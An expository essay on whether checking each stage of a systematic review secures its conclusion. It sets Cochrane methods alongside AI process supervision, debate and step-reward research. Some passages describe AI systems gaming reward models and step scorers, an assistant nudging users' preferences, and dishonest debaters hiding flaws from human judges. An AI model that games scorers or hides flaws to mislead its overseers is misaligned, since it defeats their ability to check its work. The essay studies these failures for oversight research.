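# Whether checking each stage of a systematic review secures the correctness of its conclusion

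## The stages of a systematic review and the supervision of a process

In a systematic review, reviewers answer a set question, such as whether a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack, by searching for existing research, deciding which studies to include, copying out their results and combining them. They follow a protocol, a plan they write in advance that sets out what each stage must do. *Starting a review* (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024) is the first chapter of the handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that prepares reviews to inform decisions about health and social care. It describes the aim as gathering all the evidence that meets criteria fixed beforehand, using methods chosen to keep bias low. Drug regulators and insurers rely on such reviews, so a review must be correct and also, in the chapter's words, "be seen to be correct".

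The conclusion of a systematic review is hard to confirm directly, because the review is done to estimate something nobody knows, such as a drug's true effect. A reader can inspect the work done at each stage, but whether sound work at every stage produces a sound conclusion is a separate question. AI researchers have faced much the same problem when deciding whether to grade a system on its answers or on the steps it took to reach them.

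### From protocol to included studies

A review involves many judgements, and reviewers who already know the studies' results may make them to favour the conclusion they want. To guard against this, the team writes a protocol that fixes in advance the question (usually as a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome), the criteria a study must meet, the search, the tool for judging bias, the statistical method and any subgroups they plan to examine. Lasserson and colleagues concede that this protection is imperfect, because the studies usually exist before the protocol does and the team often knows some of the results when writing it.

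Reviewers first search databases of journal articles. They may also look for unpublished work, since a study's chance of publication can depend on what it found. For the same reason, Cochrane tells them not to restrict the search by language or publication status. The priority at this stage is recall, the share of all eligible studies that a search or screening step keeps. A search with high recall returns a long list of mostly irrelevant records.

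Reviewers screen the list of records to shorten it, comparing each record with the inclusion criteria, normally by title and abstract first and then by full text for those that remain. At least two people do this independently to catch each other's mistakes, and Cochrane will not publish a review that one person proposes to carry out alone.

During extraction, reviewers copy numbers from the included papers and sometimes have to do calculations with them. For each trial, they might record how many patients were in each group and how many of those patients had a heart attack. Trial reports present results in different forms, and Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) note in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* that reviewers may have to convert results before using them.

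The reviewers also have to judge how far to believe each study. With RoB 2, Cochrane's current tool for randomised trials, they assess five places where bias, or systematic error, can enter: randomisation, departures from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and the choice of which result to report. Cochrane warns against confusing bias with imprecision, which is random error that a larger trial would tend to reduce. Bias shifts a trial's result in a particular direction however many patients it enrols, so several trials can agree closely and all be wrong.

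### Pooling, with a worked example

Pooling, or meta-analysis, combines the extracted results into one figure. This figure can mislead badly if the team has neglected the earlier stages, so the handbook's chapter *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) opens with a section headed "Do not start here!"

Suppose five trials have tested the heart drug. The result of each is a risk ratio, the risk of a heart attack with the drug divided by the risk without it. If 12 of 100 treated patients and 20 of 100 untreated patients have an attack, the risk ratio is 0.6. Statisticians use the natural logarithm of the ratio so that halving the risk and doubling it are equally far from zero, in opposite directions. A log risk ratio of zero means no effect, and a negative one means the drug helps. Each trial also has a standard error, which measures how far chance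 alone might have moved its result.

The pooled estimate is a weighted average. In the common-effect model, which assumes that all the trials estimate one and the same underlying effect, the weight of a trial is one over its squared standard error:

pooled estimate = Σ(Yᵢ × Wᵢ) / ΣWᵢ, where Wᵢ = 1 / SEᵢ²

Here Yᵢ is the log risk ratio of trial i, and SEᵢ is its standard error. This way of setting the weights leaves the least uncertainty in the average.

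| Trial | Log risk ratio | Risk ratio | Standard error | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | -0.40 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 25 | 12% |
| B | -0.30 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 16 | 8% |
| C | -0.15 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 100 | 48% |
| D | -0.15 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 4 | 2% |
| E | -0.05 | 0.95 | 0.125 | 64 | 31% |

The weights sum to 209, and the products of weight and log risk ratio (-10, -4.8, -15, -0.6 and -3.2) sum to -33.6. Dividing the second sum by the first gives a pooled estimate of -0.161. Its standard error is one over the square root of 209, or about 0.069. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from -0.296 to -0.025. Converting back from logarithms gives an estimate that the drug multiplies the risk of a heart attack by 0.85, with an interval from 0.74 to 0.98.

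Trials C and E carry more than three quarters of the weight, while trial D carries very little. Only trial A has an interval that excludes zero on its own, and only barely. The pooled interval also excludes zero, but its upper end is only 0.025 from zero, which represents no effect. A random-effects model allows the true effect to differ between trials. It adds an estimate of that variation to every squared standard error, which shifts weight from large trials to small ones. These five trials vary no more than expected by chance, so the simplest version of the model leaves their weights unchanged.

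Last, the team rates the certainty of the evidence, which is how much confidence to place in the pooled estimate given the risk of bias, disagreement between trials and other possible weaknesses. Cochrane reviews use the GRADE scheme, which rates certainty from high to very low, and the team has to plan this assessment in the protocol, like the rest of the review.

### Process-based and outcome-based supervision

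In 2022 Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant named Elicit, published an essay that placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. Designers of a process-based system break the task into pieces that a human can understand, and they supervise the reasoning steps directly. Designers of an outcome-based system optimise it as a whole and supervise only the final result. Supervision here covers both judging a system and training it.

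One of Ought's examples is a system that answers questions. In the outcome-based version, a single neural network maps questions to answers. In the process-based version, one network writes a search query, another picks relevant extracts from the results, and a third condenses a long answer into a short one. Each learns its own task from human demonstrations or feedback. Designers could also mix the two approaches, for example by keeping the separate networks but training the first to write whichever queries lead to highly rated final answers.

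Ought gave two main reasons to prefer supervising the process. One is that it works where nobody can observe the outcome. Nobody can grade a forecast of a vaccine's effects over thirty years until that time has passed, and much of policy and theoretical research has a similar problem, but a supervisor can still judge whether each step towards the forecast makes sense. Engineers could not observe the outcome in advance for the James Webb Space Telescope either, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it.

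The other reason is that supervising the process leaves less room for gaming. Any measure of outcomes is a proxy, and when a system is under strong pressure to score well on it, making things look good may be easier than making them good. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. An assistant rewarded for users' total satisfaction over many conversations could increase its reward by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action by itself, the assistant could still nudge them, but training would not reward an action for the later change in their preferences.

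Ought chose literature review as its own example of a task where one can expect a correct answer only from a good process. To find out whether iron supplements would help you, you might pin down the question, search for papers, and ask of each whether it studied people like you, whether it is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and whether its risk of bias is tolerable. You would then discard the papers that fail and summarise the rest. This is nearly a systematic review in miniature, except that if no study survives, Ought's procedure is to relax the question and search again. A protocol exists largely to stop reviewers from adjusting the question in the light of what they found. (Ought did say that the procedure was far from great.)

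The scheme depends on someone reducing the long task to short tasks that are each meaningful independently of the others. Ought called this the fundamental problem. Ought also admitted that supervising process is at a competitive disadvantage, because end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric and had already replaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing.

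### What the mathematics experiments found

The essay reported no experiments. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran an experimental comparison the same year, using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured final-answer error, which is the share of problems with a wrong final answer, and trace error, which is the share of correctly answered problems whose written solution contains at least one wrong step, as judged by human annotators.

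Both systems compared below started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. For the outcome-based system, the researchers sampled 96 solutions to each training problem and trained the model on those that ended in the right answer, over several rounds. For the process-based system, they trained the model to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. At test time, each system again produced 96 solutions, and the researchers picked one by majority vote over the final answers or by using a reward model, a second model that scores solutions.

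| Training signal | Final-answer error, majority vote | Trace error, majority vote | Final-answer error, reward model | Trace error, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | 22.3% | 11.4% | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two kinds of training produced about equally accurate answers, and outcome-based training needed only a few tokens of human labelling per problem, while process-based training needed hundreds. But they differed in the quality of the reasoning. One solution from an outcome-trained model reached the correct total of 12 face masks using the claim that "there are 2 days in a day". The figures for reasoning errors are rough. Annotators read 200 solutions per system, and the 19.8% error rate is the average of 7.9%, which counts only solutions where both annotators saw an error, and 31.7%, which counts those where at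 least one did.

The reward model behind the 4.4% in the last column was trained only on final answers, yet its judgements of individual steps matched human step labels 85% of the time and final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a good step is easier to learn than working out the answer, and they cautioned that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. As a rule of thumb, they suggested using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

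At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using a stronger model (GPT-4), much more human feedback and a harder set of problems called MATH. Human labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 machine-written solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and they scored a whole solution by multiplying those probabilities.

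The researchers sampled many solutions to each test problem, selected the one the reward model scored highest, and checked its final answer. They did not use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. Selecting with the step-trained reward model gave a right answer on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, and it beat selecting with an outcome-trained one regardless of how many solutions were sampled. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step-trained model's selections were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

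The two reward models had been trained on different data, which made them hard to compare, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical data, using their large step-trained model in place of human labellers. The models trained on step labels performed best at every amount of data. Models trained on the large model's labels for whole solutions also did better than those trained on a mechanical check of the final answer, because the check gives full credit to a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

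Later work has found many right answers reached through faulty reasoning. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) uses *MathOlympiadEval*, a set of hard problems with human grading of the reasoning, and reports that models rewarded for outcomes gave the right answer 80.1% of the time and correct reasoning 39.7% of the time. About half of the right answers therefore rested on faulty steps, a far higher share than Uesato and colleagues had measured on grade-school problems. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) attributes the most serious cases to recall, where the model appears to have the answer already and jumps to it regardless of the written argument. In that study, rewarding the reasoning worked better than rewarding answers alone, though it depended on strong outside models to produce the grading rubrics.

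Supervising only the steps can also fail. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a very small model (half a billion parameters) that received only process rewards tended to write solutions whose individual steps looked plausible but contradicted one another. Mixing process and outcome rewards led to fewer catastrophic errors. This is weak evidence about larger systems, because the model was so small and another language model served as judge. Still, this is the failure to worry about in a review, since a person who reads one step at a time could miss it.

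Human reading is expensive, so step labels have also come to rely on it less. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several methods that derive the labels from outcomes instead. One of these, Math-Shepherd, rates a step by having a model continue from it several times and counting how often the continuations reach the correct answer. Much of what is now called process supervision therefore requires knowing the correct answer in advance.

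### Where reviewing fits the idea

A systematic review has the written stages that process-based supervision requires, and its protocol states what each stage is for. Each stage leaves a record that an outsider can inspect, such as a list of the studies found, a list of exclusions with reasons, a table of extracted numbers or a calculation. Lasserson and colleagues say that reviews have to hold up as "auditable processes" in legal settings. AI systems that run whole reviews, like the one Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) describe in *PARIS*, save each stage's output to a file so that others can audit it. There is no answer key for a review's conclusion, so Uesato and colleagues' rule of thumb favours supervising the process.

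Checking the stages of a systematic review is less like process supervision than it appears, partly because the steps differ. A reader can check most steps in a school algebra problem from the page alone. To check that a reviewer rightly excluded a trial, someone has to read about the trial, and to check a search, they need some idea of what is missing from its results. *PRO-Step* (2026) makes a similar distinction within AI research. It reports that work on step-checking has concentrated on formal reasoning, and that systems that retrieve documents as they reason also need a check on whether the retrieved text supports the step.

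Training on steps also differs from auditing them. Training on step labels changes the system, and over thousands of rounds the system can learn what the grader overlooks. *VeriGate* (2026) cites studies in which models trained directly against step scores exploited flaws in the scorer without reasoning any better. This weakens Ought's second argument, since a learned step grader can also be gamed. An audit of a finished review involves much less of this pressure. Human reviewers may know what the checker looks for, but they have not been optimised against it. However, an audit does not by itself improve the review. It provides information about finished work, and someone still has to decide how much weight to give a pass. Lightman and colleagues' experiment is closer to an audit than to training, because their reward model only selected among finished solutions.

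The researchers in that experiment knew that checking steps had helped because they could count the right answers at the end, which is how they got the 78.2%. Nobody can calculate such a figure for systematic reviews whose true answers are unknown. The case for checking the stages of those reviews has to rest mostly on an argument about how the stages fit together and on evidence about how errors in particular stages affect the result.

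## The argument from checked stages to a trusted conclusion

Whether checking each stage of a review ensures a correct result depends on what "correct" means. People use the word in three senses, and a result can be correct in one sense and wrong in another.

### Three senses of "correct"

A result is faithful if it is the one the team would have reached by following the protocol without error at any stage. Accurate copying does not ensure this. A trial of a heart drug might report heart attacks after one year and after five, both for everyone who entered the trial and for those who kept taking the tablets. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *MetaRigor* that a reviewer can extract a correct number from such a report and still have the wrong result for the protocol. Their AI system for meta-analysis therefore identifies each result by its study, comparison, population, outcome, time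 point and conditions of analysis.

In a looser sense, a review is correct if its conclusion has the direction and certainty that a faithful result would support, even if its numerical estimate is slightly off. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug would seldom care whether the risk ratio was 0.85 or 0.86.

Finally, a result is true if it agrees with the effect in the world that the review set out to estimate.

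The five heart-drug trials from the worked example can show how one of these senses can apply without another. Suppose the drug does nothing, and the trials favour it only because of a flaw in how hospitals recorded heart attacks, which no trial report mentions. Three teams review the trials under the same protocol. The first makes no mistakes. The second swaps the treated and untreated groups in trial D, the smallest, changing its log risk ratio from -0.15 to +0.15. The third makes the same mistake with trial C, the largest.

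| Team | Pooled risk ratio (95% interval) | Faithful? | Same conclusion as the faithful result? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 0.85 (0.74 to 0.98) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Groups swapped in trial D | 0.86 (0.75 to 0.98) | No | Yes | No |
| Groups swapped in trial C | 0.98 (0.86 to 1.13) | No | No | Yes, by luck |

The careful team reports a benefit that does not exist, while the team with the worst error comes closest to the truth. A good check on extraction would catch that error, but correcting it would move the team's answer further from the truth. Better checking can therefore make a conclusion less accurate. This is no reason to leave the error in, since nobody could know in advance that it would help.

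### The five premises

Someone who trusts a review because its stages passed their checks is relying on five claims:

1. Checks: a stage that passes its check has met its specification, which is the statement of what its output must satisfy.
2. Tolerance: the errors that remain after checking barely move the result.
3. Hand-offs: each stage's output keeps its meaning when it becomes the next stage's input.
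4. Choices: the specifications leave no room for different conclusions, so any two teams that met them all would conclude the same thing.
5. Evidence: the studies that the team found are a sound basis for estimating the effect in the world.

The first four premises work together. A stage check is any test of one stage that takes its input as given, so a pass shows at most that the team handled that input properly. If the hand-offs are also sound, each stage received the input it was supposed to receive, so the team's work is sound from the search to the pooled estimate, apart from any errors the checks missed. The tolerance premise is that those errors are too small to matter. The premise about choices is needed because a protocol might allow several analyses with conflicting results, and then there would be no single faithful result.

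Together these four premises give at most a faithful result, or one close enough to it to support the same conclusion. They all compare the team's work with the protocol, and they could all hold for an impeccable review of five fabricated trials. To get from there to the truth, one needs the premise about evidence. The distance between the reported result and the true effect has two parts:

|reported − true| ≤ |reported − faithful| + |faithful − true|

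For the team that swapped the groups in trial D, the reported log risk ratio is -0.155, the faithful one is -0.161 and the true one is zero. The reported value is 0.006 from the faithful one, which is 0.161 from the true one. Perfect stage checks would remove the 0.006 difference.

A defender of stage checks could object that a review also assesses the trials themselves. If the protocol requires the team to rate every trial for risk of bias and lower its certainty accordingly, a checker can ask whether the team did so properly. This addresses some of the concern about evidence, because it helps with flaws that can be seen in the trial reports. But in the invented case, the reports contain nothing about the hospitals' records, so the assessors could follow RoB 2 exactly and find nothing wrong.

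### Joining one stage's guarantee to the next

Computer scientists have a precise account of when separately checked steps add up to a checked whole. In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, set out rules for proving that a program does what its author intended. He wrote P{Q}R for the claim that if statement P is true before program Q starts, then statement R will be true when it finishes. P is called the precondition. His rule of composition covers two programs that run one after the other:

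if P{Q₁}R₁ and R₁{Q₂}R, then P{Q₁; Q₂}R

One of Hoare's examples is a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It starts with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q of zero, then repeatedly subtracts y from r and adds one to q until r is smaller than y. Dividing 17 by 5 takes the remainder from 17 to 12, 7 and 2 while the quotient rises from 0 to 3. The opening lines guarantee that x = r + y × q, which in this example is 17 = 17 + 5 × 0. If this equation holds when the loop begins, each pass preserves it, so it still holds at the end: 17 = 2 + 5 × 3. Hoare could write separate proofs for the opening and the loop and then join them, because the opening guarantees exactly what the proof about the loop requires.

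Each step's guarantee must imply the next step's assumption, but the two need not be identical. Under another of Hoare's rules, a program that guarantees R also guarantees anything that follows logically from R, so the guarantee can be stronger than the assumption.

In a review, one stage's guarantee can easily be weaker than the next stage's assumption. Suppose the screeners guarantee that every report on their list describes an eligible trial, and the statistician assumes that every row of the data comes from a different trial. Researchers often publish several reports of one trial, so the assumption can be false even when the guarantee holds. If the list contains two reports of trial A, that trial counts twice, even though the screeners met their specification and the statistician calculated correctly. The pooled risk ratio moves from 0.85 to 0.83, and the upper end of its interval from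 0.98 to 0.94, so the evidence looks stronger than it is. To prevent this, someone also has to match reports to trials and guarantee that the matching is correct.

*meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) describes a ten-stage AI review pipeline with "data contracts" that specify the file format at each boundary between stages. These contracts are useful, but they set a weaker condition than Hoare's. A column of whole numbers headed "events" has the right format whether the events happened within one year or five. The contracts are only documentation so far, although Lin and Yeh plan to have software enforce them.

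Hoare's rule guarantees the final result only if the precondition of the first step holds. For a review, a modest precondition such as "the databases contain these records" is enough to conclude that the pooled estimate follows from the records as the protocol prescribes. To conclude that the estimate is close to the drug's real effect, one would need a much stronger assumption about the studies behind those records. Composing the stages can carry that assumption through the review without establishing that it is true. Hoare acknowledged a similar gap in programming. He wrote that his techniques could prove a program correct if the user's intentions "can be described rigorously" as statements about the program's variables, and if the compiler and the hardware behaved as the proof assumed.

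### The arithmetic of combined errors

Hoare's rule combines results that are certain, whereas checking a stage of a review gives only a probability that the stage is right. Suppose that the search, screening, extraction and pooling each have a 0.95 probability of being right. The probability that at least one is wrong is at most 4 × 0.05 = 0.20, so the probability that all four are right is at least 0.80, however the errors are related. If the errors are independent, it is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. If they always occur in the same reviews, perhaps because some teams are careless at every stage, it is 0.95.

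The 0.81 figure also follows without assuming independence. Because a stage check takes the input as given, the 0.95 can be read as the probability that a stage is right if everything before it was right. Multiplying the four conditional probabilities gives the probability that all the stages are right, however the stages depend on one another.

Lin and Yeh do the same calculation for their ten stages and get 60%, but they think this substantially overstates the problem. People correct some errors at the pipeline's five points of human decision. Ordinary statistical software does the pooling, so the language model cannot introduce errors there. Wrongly rejecting a study does not affect how the system handles the others, though the study's absence can still shift the average. These are reasons to expect a figure above 60%, but Lin and Yeh report no validation data and call for a proper analysis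 of how errors spread.

A stage also consists of many smaller steps. In a review of 30 trials, extracting the counts of patients and heart attacks in both groups of each trial means copying 120 numbers. If each is right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, the probability that all are right is 0.98¹²⁰, or about 9%, and the expected number of mistakes is 2.4.

| Steps | Probability that each is right | All right, at least | All right, if independent |
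|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 120 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 120 | 0.9996 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The last row gives the accuracy the extractors would need for a 95% chance of a perfect table, about one mistake in 2,500 numbers.

According to these figures, an extraction stage like this one is free of error 9% of the time. If "right" means free of error in the four-stage calculation, the chance that all four stages are right falls to about 8%. The calculation's figure of 0.95 is plausible for extraction only if "right" means good enough.

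If the hand-offs are sound and the protocol settles the choices, error-free stages are sufficient for a faithful result, but they are not necessary. Two mistakes can cancel out, and a wrong number may never enter the pooled estimate. Even errors that alter the result may leave the conclusion unchanged. Suppose one extraction error in twenty is large enough, and in an important enough trial, to change the conclusion by itself. Each number then has a 0.001 chance of containing such an error, and the chance that none of the 120 does is 0.999¹²⁰, or 89%. With the same extraction accuracy, ten times as many reviews count as successes as when every number had to be correct.

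The figure of one in twenty is invented, and the real share will vary widely between reviews. In the heart-drug example, swapping the groups in trial D doesn't change the conclusion, but the same mistake in any one of the other four trials makes the interval include no effect. The calculation also treats each error as if it acted alone. Random errors in different directions partly cancel out, but an extractor who habitually reads the wrong column may make many small errors that add up.

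### The preface paradox

Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, raises a philosophical objection to moving from trust in each part to trust in the whole. He imagines an author who believes every statement in his new book. Because readers found mistakes in his earlier books, the author also believes, and perhaps says in the preface, that at least one statement in this one is false. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, yet they cannot all be true.

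A reviewer with a table of 120 numbers is in the author's position. The reviewer can be 98% confident in each number and 91% confident that the table contains a mistake. If it can be reasonable to accept every item and reject the claim that they are all correct, then accepting every stage of a review because it passed its check does not yet justify accepting the whole review.

Makinson's tentative solution was to distinguish between the rationality of each belief and the rationality of the set as a whole. The story of the author establishes only the first. He admitted that this has a "perhaps unwelcome" implication, since an author who wants a rational set of beliefs will have to change some of them. One way is to hold each statement with a degree of confidence instead of believing it outright, as in the arithmetic above. Nearly fifty years later, in *Logical questions behind the lottery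 and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) concluded that joining separately supported conclusions with "and" is unreliable under uncertainty, though he partly rehabilitated the practice as a "lossy" rule. The bound for four stages illustrates the loss, since each stage added to the claim adds 0.05 to the doubt about it.

The objection succeeds against the claim that a review with checked stages contains no errors. It is weaker against the claim that the review's conclusion is right, because the conclusion does not assert every number in the table. A historian can get a date wrong and still be right about the causes of the war. Similarly, a pooled estimate is an average, and the team that swapped the groups in trial D reached the same conclusion as the team that made no mistakes. The preface paradox therefore makes the argument depend more on the tolerance premise. The conclusion still requires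 the search, screening, extraction and pooling all to be adequate, but combining only four claims lowers confidence only slightly.

### Obfuscated arguments

Makinson's author made honest mistakes. A person or an AI system that wants to defend a false conclusion might instead build an argument in which the mistake is very hard to find. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this was often possible. They were testing debate, a proposed method of supervising AI in which two systems defend different answers before a human judge who could not settle the question alone. The debaters break their arguments into ever smaller claims until they reach one that the judge can assess. In these tests, people played the debaters and argued about physics problems.

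Barnes and Christiano called the troublesome cases obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the flaws are. Only a few steps are flawed, and the argument is too large for anyone to find a flaw by checking steps at random. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. In both cases, the judge hears one side call a complicated argument trustworthy and the other insist that it contains a mistake somewhere, and almost every step the judge inspects is fine.

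Formal logic gives a debater a way to defend a false claim F. The debater picks another claim A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false, but a judge can't tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater can then split each assertion into two more in a similar way, using new claims with even chances. After seven rounds of splitting there are 128 assertions, and 127 of them are true. A judge who examined one at random would find it sound more than 99% of the time.

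Barnes and Christiano also give an example with a very large number that a quick test shows is not prime, although nobody can find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, and an opponent who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool anyone in practice, because the honest argument (a proof that the test works) looks so different. They could find no such difference in their physics debates, where the honest arguments were long too. Two that they had drawn less than half of already contained about 30 claims each. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater.

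They concluded that we can trust a large argument only if a random search would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. That requires the argument to be either small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it contains many flaws.

Some parts of a systematic review are small enough to check completely. A second person can compare all 120 extracted numbers with the trial reports, and will usually notice if one is wrong. Checking only a sample is much weaker, since a checker who samples 20 of the 120 will miss a single wrong number five times out of six. The search is harder to check. Finding one missed trial that would change the answer would refute the claim that there are none, but a checker may have no quick way to find one.

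Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, address the problem with a form of debate in which the opponent does not have to locate the flaw. One system, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it disputes and says whether that probability is too high or too low. The two repeat this process on that subclaim until the last round, when human judgement settles the dispute. The prover gains only if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error, and it gains more if the error is large.

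Suppose the prover has hidden one false subclaim among q subclaims, and neither system can tell which it is. The estimator gives each subclaim a 1/q chance of being false. The prover will most likely pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only 1/q. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error is at most 1/q², so the prover gains very little by hiding the flaw.

But the estimator can also spread small doubts over an honest argument. An honest prover is sure of being able to win only if its argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the main answer is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. When an argument needs all q of its subclaims to be true, ρ is q. For the four stages, ρ is 4, which gave the earlier figure of 4 × 0.05. For 120 numbers that must all be right, ρ is 120.

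Their example of a more stable claim is that most of the scientific literature supports a certain drug. If two thirds of the studies find that it works, someone would have to overturn a quarter of those favourable studies to eliminate the majority, so ρ is 4 whether there are twelve studies or twelve hundred. This is close to a quantified version of the tolerance premise.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win against any estimator. They also prove that a suitable estimator with comparable computing power can win on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable. The method therefore rejects some true claims for which the prover has only fragile arguments, because it cannot distinguish these from obfuscated false ones. The proof concerns incentives over many questions and does not guarantee the verdict on any particular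 one. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. Three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the error.

It is less clear that the method works with real systems. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models to play the two roles and found that they settled into degenerate strategies, such as exploiting the estimator's weaknesses, instead of the honest play that the theory predicts. Debate in general has had better results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate helped weaker models judge stronger ones on code, logic and mathematics, as long as the judge was already capable enough.

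The idea of stability can be applied to a systematic review even if the review doesn't use debate. The heart-drug review is much less stable than a majority vote among hundreds of studies, because swapping the groups in any one of four of its five trials would remove its finding of a benefit. This makes it nearly as fragile as an argument in which every step has to be right. An auditor with limited time should recheck those four trials in full before looking at trial D.

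## What a passed stage check establishes

The first of the five premises is that a stage that passes its check has met its specification. The more easily flawed work could also pass, the less a pass supports this. An auditor who rechecks the four trials has only 16 numbers to compare with the trial reports, and if they all match, the copying is almost certainly right, but few checks on a review are this conclusive.

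Suppose that 30 of every 100 extraction tables contain a serious error, and that a check catches 80% of these and never rejects a sound table. Then 76 tables pass, and 6 of those, or about 8%, still contain a serious error. If flawed tables passed as often as sound ones, 30% of the passing tables would be flawed, the same share as before the check, so passing would be no evidence that a table was sound.

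### Four kinds of check

A check of procedure tests whether the team followed the protocol, for example by searching the named databases and trying out the inclusion criteria on a few records first. A pass establishes that they did these things, but they may have done them badly. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues, 2019) includes an example. Two reviewers in food safety tested their screening on 50 records before starting. One of them, who had more than two years' experience of such work, then missed 11 of the 19 eligible studies in one review.

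To compare a stage's output with its source, a checker takes an item from the output and looks it up in the source. If the extraction table and the trial report both give 12 heart attacks among 100 treated patients, the extractor copied the numbers correctly, though perhaps from the wrong outcome. Checking the table against the reports can reveal wrong entries but not missing ones. To find missing entries, the checker has to start from the reports. A search can't be checked for missed studies this way, because there is no complete list of relevant studies to start from.

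Another option is to have two people do the same task separately and compare their answers. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. They can also agree and both be wrong, and the chance of that depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

Finally, a checker can re-read a random sample of a stage's output to estimate how many errors remain in the rest. The sample puts an upper limit on the number of undetected errors, but that limit can be much looser than it looks.

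### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a team has included 20 studies and excluded 8,000 records. A colleague re-reads 300 of the excluded records, chosen at random, and finds none eligible. If a share p of the excluded records were eligible, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the share of excluded records that were eligible is about 1%. The rule of three, a common shortcut, approximates this bound as 3/n when a sample of n records contains no errors.

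An error rate of at most 1% allows for up to 80 errors among the 8,000 records. If there are 80 and each is a separate study, the team found only 20 of 100 eligible studies, a recall of 20%. The team may have missed nothing, but a team that had missed four in five eligible studies would still get a clean sample about one time in twenty.

A larger sample narrows the range slowly. If the colleague reads a fraction f of the excluded records, the chance of overlooking all of M eligible ones is about (1 − f)ᴹ, which gives these limits:

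| Excluded records re-read, none eligible | Eligible records the team could still have missed | Lowest recall not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 80 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 22 | 48% |
| 3,000 | 6 | 77% |
| 5,100 | 2 | 91% |

The colleague would have to re-read nearly two thirds of the pile to show that recall is above 90%. These figures also assume that the colleague recognises every eligible record. If the colleague recognises only 80%, the first limit rises from 80 missed records to 100.

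Zabaleta and Lin (2026) report a check of this kind in *SciLitBench*. They were reviewing research on how to automate reviews, and used a combination of language models to screen most of their 42,981 records. The models excluded 36,816 records that nobody had read. Zabaleta and Lin then read a random sample of 500 of these and found 2 that were eligible, an error rate of 0.4%. At that rate, the models wrongly excluded about 147 records, with an upper bound of about 460. Since 1,819 records had been included at this stage, recall was probably about 93% and could have been as low as 80%.

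In the smaller review, the same 0.4% error rate would mean 32 studies missed and 20 found, a recall of 38%. The error rate among exclusions therefore means little until reviewers compare the number of missed studies it implies with the number found.

Zabaleta and Lin had picked this combination of models because it missed nothing in an earlier test. But the test contained at most 52 eligible records, and a method with a true recall of 94% would find all 52 about one time in twenty. They had also tried many combinations and kept one with a perfect score, which makes it more likely that luck played a part.

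### Accuracy and agreement when eligible records are rare

Accuracy is the share of all records that a screener judges correctly. The team that missed 80 of 100 studies misjudged 80 of 8,020 records, so its accuracy was 99%.

*LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) gives an extreme example, from published results, of how accuracy can mislead. On a review with 172 relevant records among about 4,500, a small, older language model reached 96.2% accuracy by rejecting every record. Another model found 82 of the relevant records but also kept 281 irrelevant ones, and its accuracy was lower, at 91.8%. Choosing between them by accuracy would therefore have favoured the model that found no relevant records. Madeyski and colleagues recommend reporting the share of relevant studies lost, and weighting a lost study ten times as heavily as an irrelevant one kept, unless the review team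 has reason to choose another ratio.

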